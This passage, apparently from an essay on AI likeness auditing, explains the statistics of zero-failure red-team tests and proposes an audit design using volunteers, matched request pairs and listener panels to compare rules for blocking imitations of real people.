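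A service that produces no likenesses in a test may still produce some in use. If each trial has probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 4.9%, so a test with no likenesses rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no likenesses.

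Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that red-team tests are strong evidence about common failures and weak evidence about rare ones. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the result hardly helps an auditor choose between the two lower rates.

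The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of a request for the same politician will tend to succeed or fail together. If 300 prompts cover 30 people with ten prompts each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts provide only as much information as about 55 independent trials. The limit then rises from 1% to about 5%, so adding people usually helps more than adding wordings.

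A clean result is even weaker evidence if the judge misses likenesses. If it detects only half of them, 300 clean trials rule out only rates above 2%, rather than above 1%. Wrongly flagged outputs are easier to handle because people can check every flag when there are few.

### An audit to compare the four views

An audit could apply all four rules to the same requests and outputs. Nobody has tested the design proposed below as a whole. It starts with perhaps 100 volunteers, some well known and some not, who agree to be imitated and bring friends or relatives to judge the results. The group should include sound-alikes and look-alikes.

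For each volunteer, the testers write matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like the pairs proposed for training, and keep them secret so that developers can't train on them. They then apply each rule separately:

| Rule | What the testers need |
|---|---|
| Measured resemblance | Recordings and photographs of the volunteer, and a threshold set on strangers |
| Consent | A record of which uses the volunteer has allowed |
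| Request | The user's words and uploads, shown to raters who don't see or hear the output |
| Recognition and effect | Answers from strangers and from people who know the volunteer, with and without a caption |

The testers also need a way to score the rules without assuming one of them is right. They could ask the volunteers which outputs they would object to, and ask the listeners whom they recognised and what they believed. For each rule, they would then report how many of the outputs it blocked drew an objection, how many misled a listener, and how many did neither. Supporters of consent would care most about the first number and supporters of recognition about the second, but both would be arguing from the same results.

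People who volunteer to be imitated probably mind it less than people who refuse, so the audit may understate how many would object. Few heads of state will volunteer, but local politicians and newsreaders might, and their audiences would recognise them.

VIPBench gives some idea of how many listeners to recruit. When about ten people judged each pair of a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, the reliability of their combined answer was 0.58, where 1 would mean that another group of the same size would give identical results. A standard formula predicts the effect of multiplying the number of listeners by m:

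new reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58 and m = 4, the result is 0.85. Tang and Groh found 0.87 for pairs of real recordings with about 40 judgements each, so 40 listeners per clip seems a sensible target. With 20 clips for each of 100 volunteers, the panel would make 80,000 judgements, about two thirds as many as VIPBench collected.

The panel should also judge pairs of genuine recordings from the same speaker. People often fail to match these, so clones can look poor without them as a baseline. In VIPBench, listeners heard two genuine recordings of one speaker as different people in 31% of responses, compared with 41% for a clone and its source.

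When the service refuses a request, the panel has no output to judge. The testers can make a similar clip with an open model, though it may be better or worse than the one the service would have made. A company that wanted a fuller audit could give the testers the outputs it blocked and the reason for each.

To find accidental likenesses, testers need prompts that name nobody. They could use the spread measure from NAMESAKES to look for ordinary prompts that keep producing the same face, as the blue T-shirt prompt might have done. A person would then have to check whether the face belonged to a real person, because some models repeat an invented face. For voices, testers could talk to the service and compare its replies with recordings of their own voices.

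The audit should also run in several languages. SpeakerSleuth used only English, and VIPBench used only American English speakers. Bilingual volunteers would be especially useful because the testers could change the language while keeping the speaker the same. However, comparing groups takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a service refuses 10% of harmless requests from one group and 5% from another, the testers need about 430 independent requests per group. If the refusal rates are 2% and 1%, they need about 2,300 per group.

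After each major update, the testers should repeat the same requests and count the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose the new version refuses 30 out of 1,000 harmless requests that the old one accepted, and accepts 10 that the old one refused. The refusal rate has risen by only two percentage points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Running the requests twice before the update would show how many outcomes change without one.
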